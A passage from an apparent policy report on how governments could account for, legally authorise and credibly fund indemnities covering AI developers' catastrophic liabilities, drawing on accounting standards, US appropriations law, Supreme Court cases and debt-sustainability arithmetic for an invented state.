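Many governments outside the United States use or adapt IPSAS 19, the international public-sector standard on provisions and contingent liabilities. Its test resembles the one in SFFAS 5. A government records a provision when a past event has created a present obligation, payment is more likely than not, and it can reliably estimate the amount. It discloses other contingent liabilities in the notes unless the chance of payment is remote. For a single obligation, the best estimate may be the most likely outcome, whereas for a large group of similar obligations it is the expected value. Under separate IPSAS rules for financial instruments, governments value many debt guarantees when they issue them. Those rules probably wouldn't apply to an AI indemnity, because it covers harm to the public rather than a borrower's default.

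Statisticians compare deficits and debts across countries using two main sets of rules, the IMF's *Government Finance Statistics Manual 2014* and the European System of Accounts, ESA 2010, which EU governments must follow. Both distinguish standardized guarantees from one-off guarantees. Governments issue standardized guarantees, such as those on student loans, in large numbers, on similar terms and usually for small amounts. The losses are fairly predictable, so the statistics include a liability for expected calls. A one-off guarantee has its own terms and a risk that statisticians can't estimate reliably. The statistics leave it out of the government's liabilities until someone calls it or a call becomes practically certain.

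An indemnity for a handful of AI developers would resemble a one-off guarantee. Under the IMF manual, the state would report it as a memorandum item beside the balance sheet, so official debt would not rise when the state made the promise. EU law also requires member states to publish information on contingent liabilities that could have a large effect on public budgets.

The table follows one year of unlimited cover, which the invented state grants on the last day of its financial year.

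| Rules | Before any disaster | After event B |
|---|---|---|
| SFFAS 51, with a $2 billion premium | $8.5 billion on the balance sheet, including the unearned premium | About $3 trillion on the balance sheet |
| SFFAS 51, with no premium | Nothing on the balance sheet | About $3 trillion on the balance sheet |
| IPSAS 19 | A note if the risk is more than remote, otherwise nothing | About $3 trillion once the state can estimate it reliably |
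| IMF manual and ESA 2010 | Not a liability; reported separately, if at all | A liability once the state's duty to pay is established |

### The IMF's code and the British approval process

The IMF also assesses how well governments report on their finances using its Fiscal Transparency Code. A government meets the basic level for guarantees if it publishes all of them at least once a year, with the beneficiaries and the gross exposure. At the good level, the law must also limit either new guarantees or the total outstanding. At the advanced level, the government must also publish the probability that beneficiaries will call the guarantees. For specific fiscal risks more broadly, another part of the code requires a discussion in words at the basic level, estimates of size at the good level, and estimates of likelihood, where practicable, at the advanced level.

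A government could reach the good level quite easily with a capped AI indemnity, because the cap gives it both the exposure and the legal limit to report. With unlimited cover, it would struggle to meet even the basic level, because it would have no gross exposure figure to publish. The advanced level would require publishing a probability, and a probability of AI catastrophe might look more reliable than it is.

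The United Kingdom tries to examine these promises before ministers make them. Since 2017, departments have needed Treasury approval for new contingent liabilities that are large, novel or contentious. They must explain why the government should take on the risk, how much it could lose, what return it will get, how it will manage the risk and whether it could afford to pay. In 2021 the government set up an advisory unit, the Contingent Liability Central Capability, within the state-owned company UK Government Investments. The unit helps departments estimate losses and set charges, and collects information on the government's existing contingent liabilities. Departments also report remote contingent liabilities to Parliament, although their accounting standards do not require this.

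A department proposing an AI indemnity would have to answer difficult questions about affordability and price while it could still add a ceiling or a fee. This scrutiny is probably more useful than a better note in the accounts afterwards. But specialists in a central unit have no more claims data on AI catastrophes than anyone else, and ministers can approve the indemnity against their advice.

### Whether to publish the maximum

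The simplest reform would be to publish the maximum the state could owe, like the $3.1 billion figure for a space launch. Anyone could then compare that maximum with the state's revenue or debt.

For unlimited cover, the accounts could show the payouts in a few scenarios, such as event B, and label them as illustrations. Otherwise, readers could easily mistake a blank entry for a promise that carries little risk.

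The worry about misleading readers is harder to dismiss. The upper estimate for legal and environmental losses that the U.S. Treasury considers reasonably possible rose from $125.1 billion in 2024 to $1,512.6 billion in 2025. Lawsuits over the proposed Pebble mine in Alaska account for $1,400 billion of the new figure. Someone who saw only the total might think the government's legal position had become far worse across the board. Adding maximum losses together can also count the same risk twice. The accounts include $2.8 trillion of cover from Ginnie Mae, which guarantees mortgage-backed securities, but other federal agencies already insure or guarantee the underlying loans.

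Explaining a maximum exposure figure does much to keep readers from mistaking it for a likely loss, and SFFAS 51 requires such an explanation alongside total cover for this reason. The US accounts report $10.7 trillion of insured bank deposits and explain that losses on that scale are extremely unlikely. There is little reason to think that readers who understand that figure would be misled by a $200 billion ceiling for AI.

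Publication could also encourage people to expect a rescue. This effect is probably small for an indemnity already in law, because developers and their lenders can read the statute. The risk is greater for implicit liabilities. If a government published an estimate of what it would spend to save a particular AI company, creditors could reasonably treat the estimate as a promise and lend to the company at lower interest rates.

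In 2003, GAO described such exposures without naming beneficiaries. It arranged them along a spectrum from explicit liabilities, such as federal debt and pensions, through financial commitments and contingencies to implicit exposures. Insurance appeared in three places because some claims had already occurred, others were possible, and the programs had also taken on risks that the accounts did not record. The implicit exposures included disaster relief and potential bailouts of important institutions, and GAO gave no dollar figures for either. It recommended that the White House budget office publish a yearly list of exposures, with cost estimates where possible.

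A government could treat AI in the same way. It would publish the ceiling on any indemnity, describe the pressure to pay more as a general risk, and not disclose which companies it might rescue. Some investors would still guess which ones, but they can already do that. Publishing the ceiling would give legislators an official figure, which they now lack, to compare with what the state could afford.

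## Who may lawfully make an open-ended promise of public money

A developer can rely on an AI indemnity only if the official who signs it has the power to commit public money. In the United States, that power comes from Congress. The Appropriations Clause of the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, and the Anti-Deficiency Act extends that limit to promises of payment. The Act (31 U.S.C. § 1341) bars federal officials from committing more than the amount available in an appropriation. It also bars them from committing the government to pay before an appropriation exists, unless a law authorizes it. Officials who break the Act can face discipline or criminal penalties, and acting in good faith does not excuse the breach itself.

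GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), a standard guide to these rules, explains why an agency can't commit itself the way a home buyer does with a 30-year mortgage. The buyer expects to keep earning, but the agency's future income depends on votes that Congress has not yet taken.

### Why signing is already a breach

Suppose an agency with $2 billion to spend this year signs a contract to cover all the harm that a developer's model does to the public. The agency owes nothing that day, but it can no longer refuse to pay if a disaster happens. The Act applies when an agency makes a commitment, not when it pays, and in a 1987 asbestos case a federal court held that a contingent promise commits appropriated money just as a definite one does. The agency must therefore have enough money to cover the promise when it signs. Because the promise has no maximum, no appropriation is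 certain to be enough, so the official who signs the contract breaks the Act even if the model never harms anyone.

The Justice Department (2012) applied this reasoning to online terms of service that include an open-ended indemnity. An employee who accepts such terms breaks the Act if they have authority to make contracts, but not if they lack it, because then the government isn't bound. A 2013 acquisition rule based on that opinion gives the example of an employee who registers for a social media account and accepts terms that hold the provider harmless. The rule also introduced a contract clause that makes such indemnities unenforceable against the government unless a statute expressly authorizes them. An AI developer therefore can't obtain a federal backstop just by including an indemnity in standard terms that an agency accepts.

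### The Comptroller General's decisions

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, has rejected open-ended indemnities for decades, often when a large claim was hard to imagine. In 1937, the Interior Department agreed to indemnify a railway company in exchange for permission to run telephone and telegraph wires across the company's land in New Mexico, and the Comptroller General held the clause void. In 1991, GAO stopped the Park Police from promising to cover claims against local police forces that helped in national parks, because nobody could know in advance how large the claims would be.

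GAO describes one exception, from 1980, that allowed the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to accept an indemnity clause in its contracts with electricity utilities. The utilities were virtual monopolies, the same clause applied to all customers of the same class, and a claim was unlikely. GAO later refused to extend the exception to a utility that wanted special terms from one agency. An AI developer would probably not qualify either, since agencies can choose among several developers and the indemnity would be a special favor.

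In another case from 1980, American scientists wanted to seed hurricanes off Australia, and the Australian government asked the United States to cover all resulting damage. The State Department suggested promising to pay only if Congress appropriated the money. GAO was dissatisfied because the United States would still be morally obliged to pay. It proposed buying private insurance and sharing the premiums with Australia, which would turn an unlimited risk into a fixed expense. Such insurance would cover little of the damage from an AI catastrophe while insurers sell policies of about $50 million.

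Agencies can make limited indemnity promises without a special statute if they have money for the purpose the indemnity serves. For example, the government could agree to pay for damage to buses it hired to take men to military medical examinations, because it could owe no more than the buses were worth. The agency normally has to set aside enough money to cover the maximum. If the maximum is too large for that, the contract must limit payment to the appropriations available at the time of the loss and must not imply that Congress will provide more.

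The Justice Department's *Indemnification Agreements and the Anti-Deficiency Act* requires these two statements and a limit on the amount. It also bars agencies from covering contractors for their own negligence, which would exclude many of the claims an AI developer would most want covered.

These clauses keep the agency within the law, but they can leave the developer with very little. If event A, the $100 billion disaster, happened on the first day of the financial year, when all of the agency's $2 billion was still available, the developer could receive at most 2% of the loss, and paying that would leave the agency nothing for its other work. If it happened late in the year, when only $40 million remained, the developer could receive at most 0.04%. GAO therefore advises agencies to ask Congress for authority before they agree to indemnities, even limited ones.

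### The Agent Orange case

Contractors without a written indemnity have tried to recover their losses from the government. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), two chemical companies argued that the government had taken on the risk when it ordered a dangerous product from them.

Between 1964 and 1968, the US government bought the herbicide Agent Orange from Hercules, the Wm. T. Thompson Company and other manufacturers for use in Vietnam. It placed the orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950, and Thompson faced civil and criminal fines if it refused. The military prescribed the formula and told the companies to identify the drums' contents only with an orange band. In the late 1970s, veterans began suing the manufacturers, alleging that dioxin, a toxic by-product in the herbicide, had made them ill. The manufacturers settled for $180 million in May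 1984, hours before the trial. Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million, and the two companies also spent more than $9 million on their defense.

Both companies asked the government to reimburse them. They relied on a 1918 case in which the Supreme Court held that a builder who follows the government's plans isn't responsible for defects in them. Thompson also argued that the government had implicitly agreed to indemnify it by forcing it to make a product whose hazards the government understood better. A federal appeals court rejected the claims. It thought the companies would have won the veterans' lawsuits at trial, and concluded that their settlement was therefore voluntary.

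The Supreme Court also ruled against the companies, by six votes to two, but for different reasons. It held that the government's specifications guaranteed only that a contractor could do the job by following them, and did not cover later claims by third parties. On Thompson's indemnity claim, the Court could enforce only an agreement the parties had actually reached, whether written or unwritten. It treated the Anti-Deficiency Act as strong evidence that they had reached none, because a contracting officer would presumably have known that the Act forbade an open-ended indemnity. The Court added that Congress had passed detailed statutes authorizing indemnities for particular contractors, which would be unnecessary if courts could infer an indemnity from the circumstances. It also rejected the companies' appeal to fairness, partly because the injured veterans could not recover from the government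 either.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, wanted to send the case back so that the companies could try to prove what the parties had understood in the 1960s. According to the companies, the government knew the herbicide was unsafe, prevented them from adding instructions for safe use, and let soldiers use the empty containers for showers and barbecues. Breyer thought a government dealing in good faith might well have accepted the risk in those circumstances. He also pointed out that the 1964 indemnity regulations were much vaguer than the later ones, so they were little evidence of what an officer would have refused to sign.

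Breyer had a good point about the evidence, since officers did sometimes sign such promises. DuPont had a contract from the Second World War with an indemnity clause, which it used decades later to claim the cost of cleaning up the site. In 2002, a trial court found that the clause plainly covered the cost but was void under the Anti-Deficiency Act. An appeals court reversed in 2004, but only because a 1944 statute had authorized such clauses and the government had in effect ratified this one. Thompson would therefore have needed both proof of an open-ended agreement and a statute that authorized it.

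Breyer also answered that the companies needed only a capped promise. If the government indemnifies a contractor up to the amount a private insurer might have covered, the cost of bearing the risk roughly equals the premiums saved, so the promise fits within the appropriation. This comes close to measuring a promise by its expected cost. By that measure, an agency with $2 billion could afford a year of AI cover capped at $200 billion, because the expected cost is $1.22 billion. The majority replied that the Act applies equally to capped indemnities and bars any for which Congress has made no appropriation. Breyer's argument would also be hard to extend to AI, because no private insurer would provide $200 billion of cover.

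### How Congress can authorize the promise

In 1986, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee asked GAO how Congress could fund an indemnity for nuclear accidents. GAO replied that Congress could not maximize both certainty of payment and its control over the money. The more Congress leaves to decide after a disaster, the less a developer or its victims can count on being paid.

The Price-Anderson Act expressly exempts its indemnity agreements from the Anti-Deficiency Act. Subsection (j) of the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* lets officials make these agreements before Congress has appropriated the money. The agreements bind the government, but Congress still has to appropriate the money to pay them. Different rules, covered later, apply to nuclear claims above the Act's ceiling.

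Congress kept more control over payments for commercial space launch accidents. The government pays claims above the launch company's insurance only to the extent that Congress has provided the money in advance or passes a law to provide it afterwards. Victims therefore have no automatic right to the $3.1 billion that GAO listed.

A permanent indefinite appropriation gives the greatest certainty because it has no fixed amount and does not need renewing each year. The terrorism insurance law uses one to cover the government's share of insured losses, so the Treasury can pay without waiting for another vote.

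Congress can also cap the amount it promises. For contractors who clean up toxic waste sites, *42 USC 9619* requires each indemnity agreement to include deductibles and limits. But a cap doesn't provide any money. With a $200 billion cap and no appropriation, developers would have a limited claim on money Congress might never appropriate. If Congress added a permanent appropriation, payment would be nearly certain up to $200 billion, and Congress could decide whether to pay anything above that.

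| Form of promise | Is the government bound before a disaster? | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Contract limited to available appropriations | Yes, but only up to the agency's uncommitted money | The agency's existing budget |
| Indemnity conditional on later appropriations | No, unless Congress has already provided the money | Usually a new vote after the disaster |
| Express exemption from the Anti-Deficiency Act | Yes | A new vote, unless the statute also provides the money |
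| Permanent indefinite appropriation | Yes | The Treasury, without a new vote |
| Fixed maximum with a permanent appropriation | Yes, up to the maximum | The Treasury, up to the maximum |

Even the strongest of these forms depends on Congress leaving the law in place. The next section covers what happens if Congress changes or repeals it.

### What an agency could promise an AI developer today

An agency that buys an AI model for its own use could agree to cover some harm from that use, within its available appropriations. It would find it much harder to justify covering harm from the developer's sales to the public, because its appropriations probably don't extend to those sales.

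The military can promise more, because *10 USC 2354* (now section 3861) allows indemnities in military research and development contracts for risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous". The indemnity covers deaths, injuries and property damage suffered by third parties, but only if they arise directly from performing the contract and insurance does not pay. A contract to develop a dangerous military AI model could plausibly qualify, but harm from a version the developer later sold to businesses probably would not.

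Public Law 85-804 is broader. It lets the government indemnify contractors when doing so would help national defense, and GAO lists it as a statutory exception to the ban on open-ended promises. Only the head of an agency can approve the indemnity, and no contractor is entitled to one. A defense secretary could probably use this law to give an AI developer very large or even unlimited cover for defense work. Using it for every commercial model would greatly stretch the meaning of national defense.

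Recent changes to the acquisition rules have not altered this. GSA (2025) kept the standard indemnity clause for Public Law 85-804 in its July 2025 version of the rewritten procurement regulations. Schwabe's *FAR Revisions for Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act* describes the rewrite of Part 50, which covers these indemnities, as a change of wording rather than substance. The four proposed rules covered in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026), published that June, did not include Part 50. The government has proposed changes to other parts separately, so a later rule could still change Part 50, but a regulation can't give agencies more power to indemnify than Congress has allowed.

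### What an AI statute would need

Congress would have to pass a law before the government could offer developers a $200 billion indemnity for commercial models. The law would need to give a named official the power to indemnify them, and either exempt the agreements from the Anti-Deficiency Act or appropriate money to cover them. An exemption alone would not guarantee payment, because a later Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

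The law should also settle whether the indemnity covers negligence. Congress excluded manufacturers' own negligence from its 1976 indemnity for makers of the swine flu vaccine, but its law on toxic waste contractors covers negligence, though not gross negligence or intentional misconduct. If an AI indemnity excluded all negligence, developers might spend years arguing with the government over whether they had been negligent, while victims waited.

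Congress could make safety a condition of coverage. Under the U.S. Code section on experimental aerospace vehicles, NASA may not indemnify a developer that fails to show it is following appropriate safety procedures. NASA and the developer must also agree to waive certain claims against each other. An AI law could similarly require developers to pass safety tests and carry a minimum amount of private insurance.

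The drafters would also have to decide who receives the money. An indemnity normally pays the liable company. A U.S. Code (2017) provision on indemnities for Department of Veterans Affairs contractors, for example, gives third parties no new rights. If an AI developer went bankrupt after a disaster, its lenders and suppliers might claim a share of the government's payment. A clause requiring the Treasury to pay victims directly would largely prevent this.

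## Whether a legislature can bind later governments to pay

Suppose Congress passes an AI indemnity law with a $200 billion ceiling and a permanent appropriation. Ten years later, an AI catastrophe causes $3 trillion of losses, and few voters want public money to go to the company that caused it. A different Congress could try to repeal the law, block the payments or stop claimants from suing. Developers, insurers and victims can rely on the original promise only if the law forbids those choices or their consequences deter Congress from making them.

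### Why a good promise becomes tempting to break

A plan that is best when a government announces it may stop being best once people have acted on it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that it can arise even if the government never changes its goals and correctly foresees the effects of its policies. The committee that awarded them the economics Nobel Prize (2004) said the problem affects many policy decisions, including tax rates and monetary policy.

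Patents are one of their examples. The promise of a temporary monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. A government that chose the best policy afresh each year would cancel the patent, and inventors would learn to expect that.

In the two-period version of their model, people make a decision x₁ in the first period, partly on the basis of the policy π₂ that they expect in the second. They then make another decision, x₂. S measures social welfare, and X₁ and X₂ are the rules that link people's decisions to policy and to their earlier choices. A government that commits to π₂ in advance takes this term into account:

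(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The first part is the effect of the expected policy on people's early decisions, and the part in square brackets is the value of changing those decisions. A government that waits until the second period to choose its policy leaves out the whole term, because x₁ is already fixed. Much of the value of catastrophe cover is in this term, because insurers sell the lower layers and lenders finance the industry before any disaster, while the state pays afterwards.

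Kydland and Prescott's other example involves the opposite temptation. A government may want to refuse to build levees so that people won't build houses on a flood plain. But people know the government will protect the houses once they are there, so they build anyway. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* applies the same reasoning to bailouts after a flood. If people have seen earlier victims receive help, they have little reason to believe a government that rules out help next time.

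A government that offers an AI indemnity with a ceiling faces both temptations. It may be tempted to break its promise to pay up to $200 billion, as with the patent, or to pay more than it promised, as with the levees. Which temptation is stronger probably depends on who receives the money. After a disaster, helping bereaved families is popular, but reimbursing the developer, or insurers that were paid to bear the risk, is much less so. Paying victims directly would therefore make the promise harder to break.

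### What American courts have enforced

The economist David Henderson suggests that the US Constitution, enforced by independent courts, is one way to handle this credibility problem. The protection courts give depends heavily on the form of the promise.

A benefit that exists only in a statute has little protection from later cuts. Ephram Nestor lost his Social Security benefits after the United States deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, because a 1954 law had ended benefits for people deported on such grounds. The Supreme Court upheld the cut in *Flemming v. Nestor* (Harlan, 1960, *SSCD 60-1. Termination of Benefits Because of Deportation*). Justice Harlan reasoned that although workers pay a tax to support the system, their benefits are not contractual and do not depend on how much tax each of them paid. Congress had also reserved the right to change the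 program, and the Constitution would forbid only a "patently arbitrary" cut. If Congress set up a compensation program for AI victims on the same terms, a later Congress could probably reduce it.

A promise to pay is safer from later legislatures if it is a contract. During the First World War, more than 4.6 million people applied for about $40 billion of government life and disability insurance. The government charged peacetime rates and bore the extra cost of war deaths. In March 1933, during the Depression, Congress tried to save money by repealing the laws behind one type of policy. The beneficiaries of two dead policyholders sued. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court held that the policies were contracts and therefore property, which the Fifth Amendment protects. Congress could cut veterans' pensions, which the law treated as gifts, but it could not cancel contracts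 to save money.

The Court sent the two beneficiaries' cases back to the lower courts without awarding any money. Congress had already passed laws in June 1933 and March 1934, the second over the president's veto, that allowed the Veterans' Administration to pay some of the cancelled claims.

A developer that signs an indemnity agreement and pays a fee for it would be in much the same position as those policyholders. The agreement could also give AI victims rights of their own, even though they would not have signed it. The beneficiaries in *Lynch* had not signed the policies either, but they could sue because the policies named them. However, Brandeis allowed that Congress might cancel contracts under "the federal police power or some other paramount power." The government had not claimed such a power in 1934, but its lawyers almost certainly would after an AI catastrophe.

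### Winning the case without getting the money

A government bond is about as firm a promise as a state can make, yet John Perry lost money on one even though the Supreme Court found its promise binding. His $10,000 bond from 1918 promised payment in gold coin "of the present standard of value." In June 1933, Congress resolved that the government could repay such debts dollar for dollar in ordinary currency. In January 1934, the president used powers granted by Congress to cut the amount of gold in a dollar, so Perry demanded $16,931.25, the value in new dollars of the gold he had been promised.

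In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not rewrite the terms on which it had borrowed, but that Perry was entitled only to his actual loss. Gold coin no longer circulated, and owners needed a license to export it, so the Court asked what the promised coin would have bought him inside the United States. Perry had not shown that $10,000 in currency bought any less, so the government owed him nothing beyond the $10,000 it had already offered.

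Justice McReynolds and three colleagues dissented, writing that the measures would bring about "repudiation of national obligations." The sums involved help explain their alarm. About $12 billion of federal debt with gold clauses was still outstanding, and paying every holder at the rate Perry demanded would have cost roughly $8 billion extra. The government lost the constitutional argument but did not have to pay the extra amount.

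The Supreme Court gave private parties a more useful victory in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the federal fund that insured deposits at savings and loans did not have enough money to close all the failed institutions, and by 1988 it was insolvent by more than $50 billion. Regulators had persuaded healthier institutions and outside investors to take over failing ones by offering favorable accounting rules instead of cash. The buyers could count an intangible asset called "supervisory goodwill" toward the capital they had to hold. Congress banned the practice in 1989. Regulators then seized two of the three institutions that later sued, while the third survived by raising private capital.

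The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the government had broken its contracts. In the main opinion, Justice Souter accepted that Congress was free to change the rules, but found that the regulators had agreed to bear the cost if it did. The ruling made the government liable for damages without fixing an amount. An AI indemnity contract could likewise state that the government will pay for any loss caused by a later change in the law.

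The largest of these disputes involved no signed contract. Under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, the federal government promised to share losses for three years with insurers that sold policies on the new exchanges. Profitable insurers would pay into a program that paid unprofitable ones. Losses were higher than expected, and three years in a row Congress barred the use of certain funds to cover the shortfall. This left insurers about $12 billion short, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That the Federal Government Is Obligated to Pay* (2020).

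In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the insurers, finding an obligation "neither contingent on nor limited by the availability of appropriations" (quoted in *Joint Status Report*, 2020). Crowell & Moring, the law firm that represented Maine Community, explains in *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Health Plans* that a lack of appropriations stops an agency from paying but does not cancel the debt. According to Morgan Lewis' *High Court Checks Government in Risk Corridors Case* (2020), Congress would have had to repeal the statute itself to end the obligation.

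This ruling protects people much less when Congress openly repeals its promise than when it quietly withholds the money. Gibson Dunn (2020) notes that Congress can still repeal obligations to make future payments. A later Congress could therefore repeal an AI indemnity that existed only in a statute before any disaster happened. Repeal after a disaster would be harder to defend, because people would already have relied on the promise and suffered the losses it covered.

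### How a court award becomes money

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The insurers could sue because the Tucker Act gives that consent for claims to money owed under a contract or under a statute that requires payment. Once a judgment is final, the Treasury can pay it without a new vote in Congress, using the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for court awards that have no other source of money.

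This would give a developer another way to collect if Congress had authorized its indemnity but never appropriated the money. The developer could sue for breach and, if it won, collect from the Judgment Fund. Congress therefore keeps less control than it may expect when it authorizes a promise but delays funding it. It can keep that control by making the promise itself conditional on a later appropriation, as it did for space launches. The government then owes nothing until Congress votes the money, so the developer has no unpaid debt to sue over.

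Congress can also withdraw the government's consent to be sued. Brandeis wrote in *Lynch* that it may do so at any time, even if someone has paid for a promise that included the right to sue. The debt would still exist, but creditors would depend on what Alexander Hamilton, quoted by Brandeis, called "the conscience of the sovereign." Congress also created the Judgment Fund, so a later law could presumably exclude AI claims from it.

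Congress would have to take away the right to sue deliberately. The 1933 repeal did not mention lawsuits, and Brandeis refused to assume that Congress would have closed the courts to people with valid contracts. Souter wrote in a footnote to *Winstar* that the government cannot escape a contract by passing a law that makes it unenforceable. One way to reconcile the two opinions is that Congress can take away the right to sue but not the debt, which would leave victims owed money that they could not sue to collect.

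### Parliamentary sovereignty in Britain

The United Kingdom does not have even this limited constitutional protection. In 1765 the jurist William Blackstone wrote that acts of Parliament reducing the power of later parliaments "bind not." Souter quoted him in *Winstar* to explain how the American position differs. Historically, no higher law limited what Parliament could do, whereas the US Constitution restricts Congress and can protect rights that an earlier Congress created.

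A British court could enforce an AI indemnity while the law behind it remained in force. But if Parliament passed a clear act cancelling the indemnity after a disaster, the court could not strike that act down, as an American court could. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Congress could leave Americans with a right they could not enforce. British developers and victims could lose the right itself, so they have more reason to ask what would discourage Parliament from cancelling the indemnity.

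### Reputation, reserves, allies and treaties

The usual reason given for expecting a government to keep such a promise is its reputation. The Supreme Court ended its 2020 opinion on the insurers with Hamilton's observation that states that keep their engagements "are respected and trusted." The invented state gives a rough idea of how much this trust might be worth. Suppose the capped promise brings it $5 billion a year of extra economic activity for as long as people believe it. After subtracting the promise's expected cost of $1.22 billion a year, the net gain is about $3.8 billion a year. At 3% interest, that gain, if permanent, is worth about $126 billion today. Breaking the promise after event B would save $200 billion, so a government that considered only these two amounts would break it.

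A later government would also have to consider its bondholders. If they took a broken promise as a warning and demanded an extra quarter of a percentage point on the state's $30 trillion debt, its interest costs would eventually rise by $75 billion a year. Borrowing $200 billion to keep the promise would add only $6 billion a year in interest, so paying would be much cheaper.

The opposite holds for Event C. Borrowing $45 trillion to keep the promise would add $1.35 trillion a year in interest, and rates on the existing debt would have to rise by 4.5 percentage points before breaking the promise cost as much as keeping it. Bondholders might want the state to break it, because borrowing another $45 trillion would put their repayment at risk.

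A state could instead set money aside in advance. If it saved $30 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP, it would have $200 billion in less than seven years and $45 trillion in 1,500 years, ignoring interest. A later government might also spend the reserve on something else. Nestor had no property right in his Social Security benefits, even though Social Security taxes support a trust fund. A reserve under independent trustees would be harder for a later government to take, though a later section covers whether a reserve of the state's own bonds is real money.

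Another approach is to give the claims to people whom politicians are afraid to upset. More than a hundred insurers pursued the $12 billion, according to *Holding Congress to Its Word*, and veterans had enough support in 1934 for Congress to override a president. Nestor, a deported former Communist, had little political support. If banks, pension funds and insurers held rights under an AI indemnity, they would lobby hard for payment after event A or B. After event C, many of them would be insolvent and competing for the same money. They might also get paid ahead of injured people with less influence.

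If a state makes its commitment by treaty, other governments can complain or retaliate if it doesn't pay. Its legislature can block payment at home but cannot repeal the duty the state owes its treaty partners. The Court remarked in a footnote to *Perry* that a sovereign's promise has real legal force if an international tribunal has jurisdiction over it. This outside pressure could make a difference for a $200 billion commitment. If the commitment were one and a half times the state's GDP, a tribunal could still order payment but could not collect the money, and the other governments might be dealing with the same disaster.

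### When a valid claim is larger than the state can pay

A developer's lawyer could argue that a well-drafted contract makes all of this unnecessary. The official had authority to sign, the Constitution protects the contract, the Tucker Act lets the developer sue, and the Judgment Fund pays whatever the court awards. This argument is fairly good for a $200 billion debt, which is less than 1% of GDP, provided Congress continues to let the courts hear such claims.

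The Judgment Fund model fails for event C because the fund is permission to spend, with no money set aside, so the Treasury would still have to find $45 trillion. If the hypothetical state collects a fifth of GDP in revenue, or $6 trillion a year, paying the award would take all of its revenue for seven and a half years. Higher taxes would fall on a population that includes most of the victims.

The state might be able to pay the full amount in newly created money. If prices doubled before the victims received it, their $45 trillion would buy what $22.5 trillion had bought before. A court would probably still treat the debt as paid, because an ordinary indemnity is a promise to pay a fixed number of dollars, whatever they will buy. Drafters could tie the payment to prices, much as Perry's bond tied it to gold. With prices doubled, the state would then owe $90 trillion, but the country would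 have no more food, housing or medical care to give the victims.

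## How large contingent liabilities affect a state's credit

The invented state would have to borrow most of the money for event B or event C, so whether it can keep its promise depends on its credit. Lenders mostly want to know whether a state's debt will stay in proportion to its economy, because tax revenue can then keep pace with interest payments. They rarely expect the state to pay off its whole debt.

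### The surplus that holds debt steady

A state's primary surplus is its revenue minus its spending other than interest. Let b be the debt and s the primary surplus, both as shares of GDP, r the average interest rate on the debt, and g the growth rate of GDP. Interest raises the debt ratio over the year and growth lowers it, so next year's ratio is b(1 + r)/(1 + g) − s. The ratio stays at b if:

s = b(r − g)/(1 + g)

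Since 1 + g is close to one, the required surplus is roughly the debt ratio times the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. The table applies this to the invented state, assuming it borrows the whole payout and its GDP stays at $30 trillion.

| | Debt as a share of GDP | Gap between interest and growth | Required primary surplus | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any disaster | 100% | 1 point | 1% of GDP | $300 billion |
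| After event B | 110% | 1 point | 1.1% | $330 billion |
| After event C | 250% | 1 point | 2.5% | $750 billion |
| After event C, with dearer borrowing | 250% | 3 points | 7.5% | $2.25 trillion |

Event B costs the state another $30 billion a year, which is small next to its revenue of $6 trillion. A loss of confidence would cost it far more. If the gap widened from one point to two, the required surplus would rise to 2.2% of GDP, mostly because of higher rates on debt the state already owed.

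After event C, with a gap of three points, the state would have to fund everything except interest payments with less than two-thirds of its revenue. It would have a little time to adjust, because old bonds keep their rates until they mature. If the higher rate applied only to the new $45 trillion of debt, the required surplus would start at 5.5% of GDP and climb toward 7.5% as the state replaced its old bonds.

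A state can also let its debt-to-GDP ratio rise for years, as the United States is doing. According to the American Action Forum, CBO expects federal debt to grow from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Event C would add about twice that increase at once.

### The American position in late 2026

The United States has kept its debt ratio fairly steady without a primary surplus because its economic growth rate has exceeded the interest rate on its debt. Nominal GDP grew by about 6% in fiscal 2026, while the average interest rate was 3.53%, according to Ma (2026), in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*. At those rates, with debt at about 100% of GDP, a primary deficit of roughly 2.5% of GDP would keep the debt ratio steady. The actual primary deficit was about $940 billion, or 2.9% of GDP.

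This advantage may not last. The 10-year Treasury yield is above 5%, and about a third of the publicly held debt, or more than $10 trillion, matures within twelve months. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects real growth of 1.8% a year from 2027. If inflation returned to the Federal Reserve's 2% target, GDP would grow by about 4% a year in cash terms. Once the government was paying 5% on all its debt, the interest rate would exceed growth by one point, as in the invented example, and the government would need a primary surplus of about 1% of GDP.

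The US deficit for fiscal 2026 was $1.99 trillion, on revenue of $5.40 trillion and spending of $7.40 trillion (WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026)). Net interest was $1.05 trillion. In a November review, Moody's put publicly held debt at $31.8 trillion and net interest at 19.5% of federal revenue, and warned that the interest share could reach about 29% by 2036 (reported in Sabah's *Moody's'ten ABD ekonomisine borç uyarısı* (2026)). In February, before the Iran war pushed yields up, CBO (2026) had projected that debt would reach 120% of GDP by 2036, above the record of 106% set in 1946.

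A $200 billion payment under a capped AI indemnity would equal about a tenth of last year's deficit, so it would hardly affect the state's credit. The $3 trillion for event B would equal about eighteen months of deficits.

### How much debt is too much

A state's "fiscal limit" is the most debt it can support if it runs the largest primary surplus it can sustain. In the simplest version, the limit is that surplus divided by the interest rate minus the growth rate.

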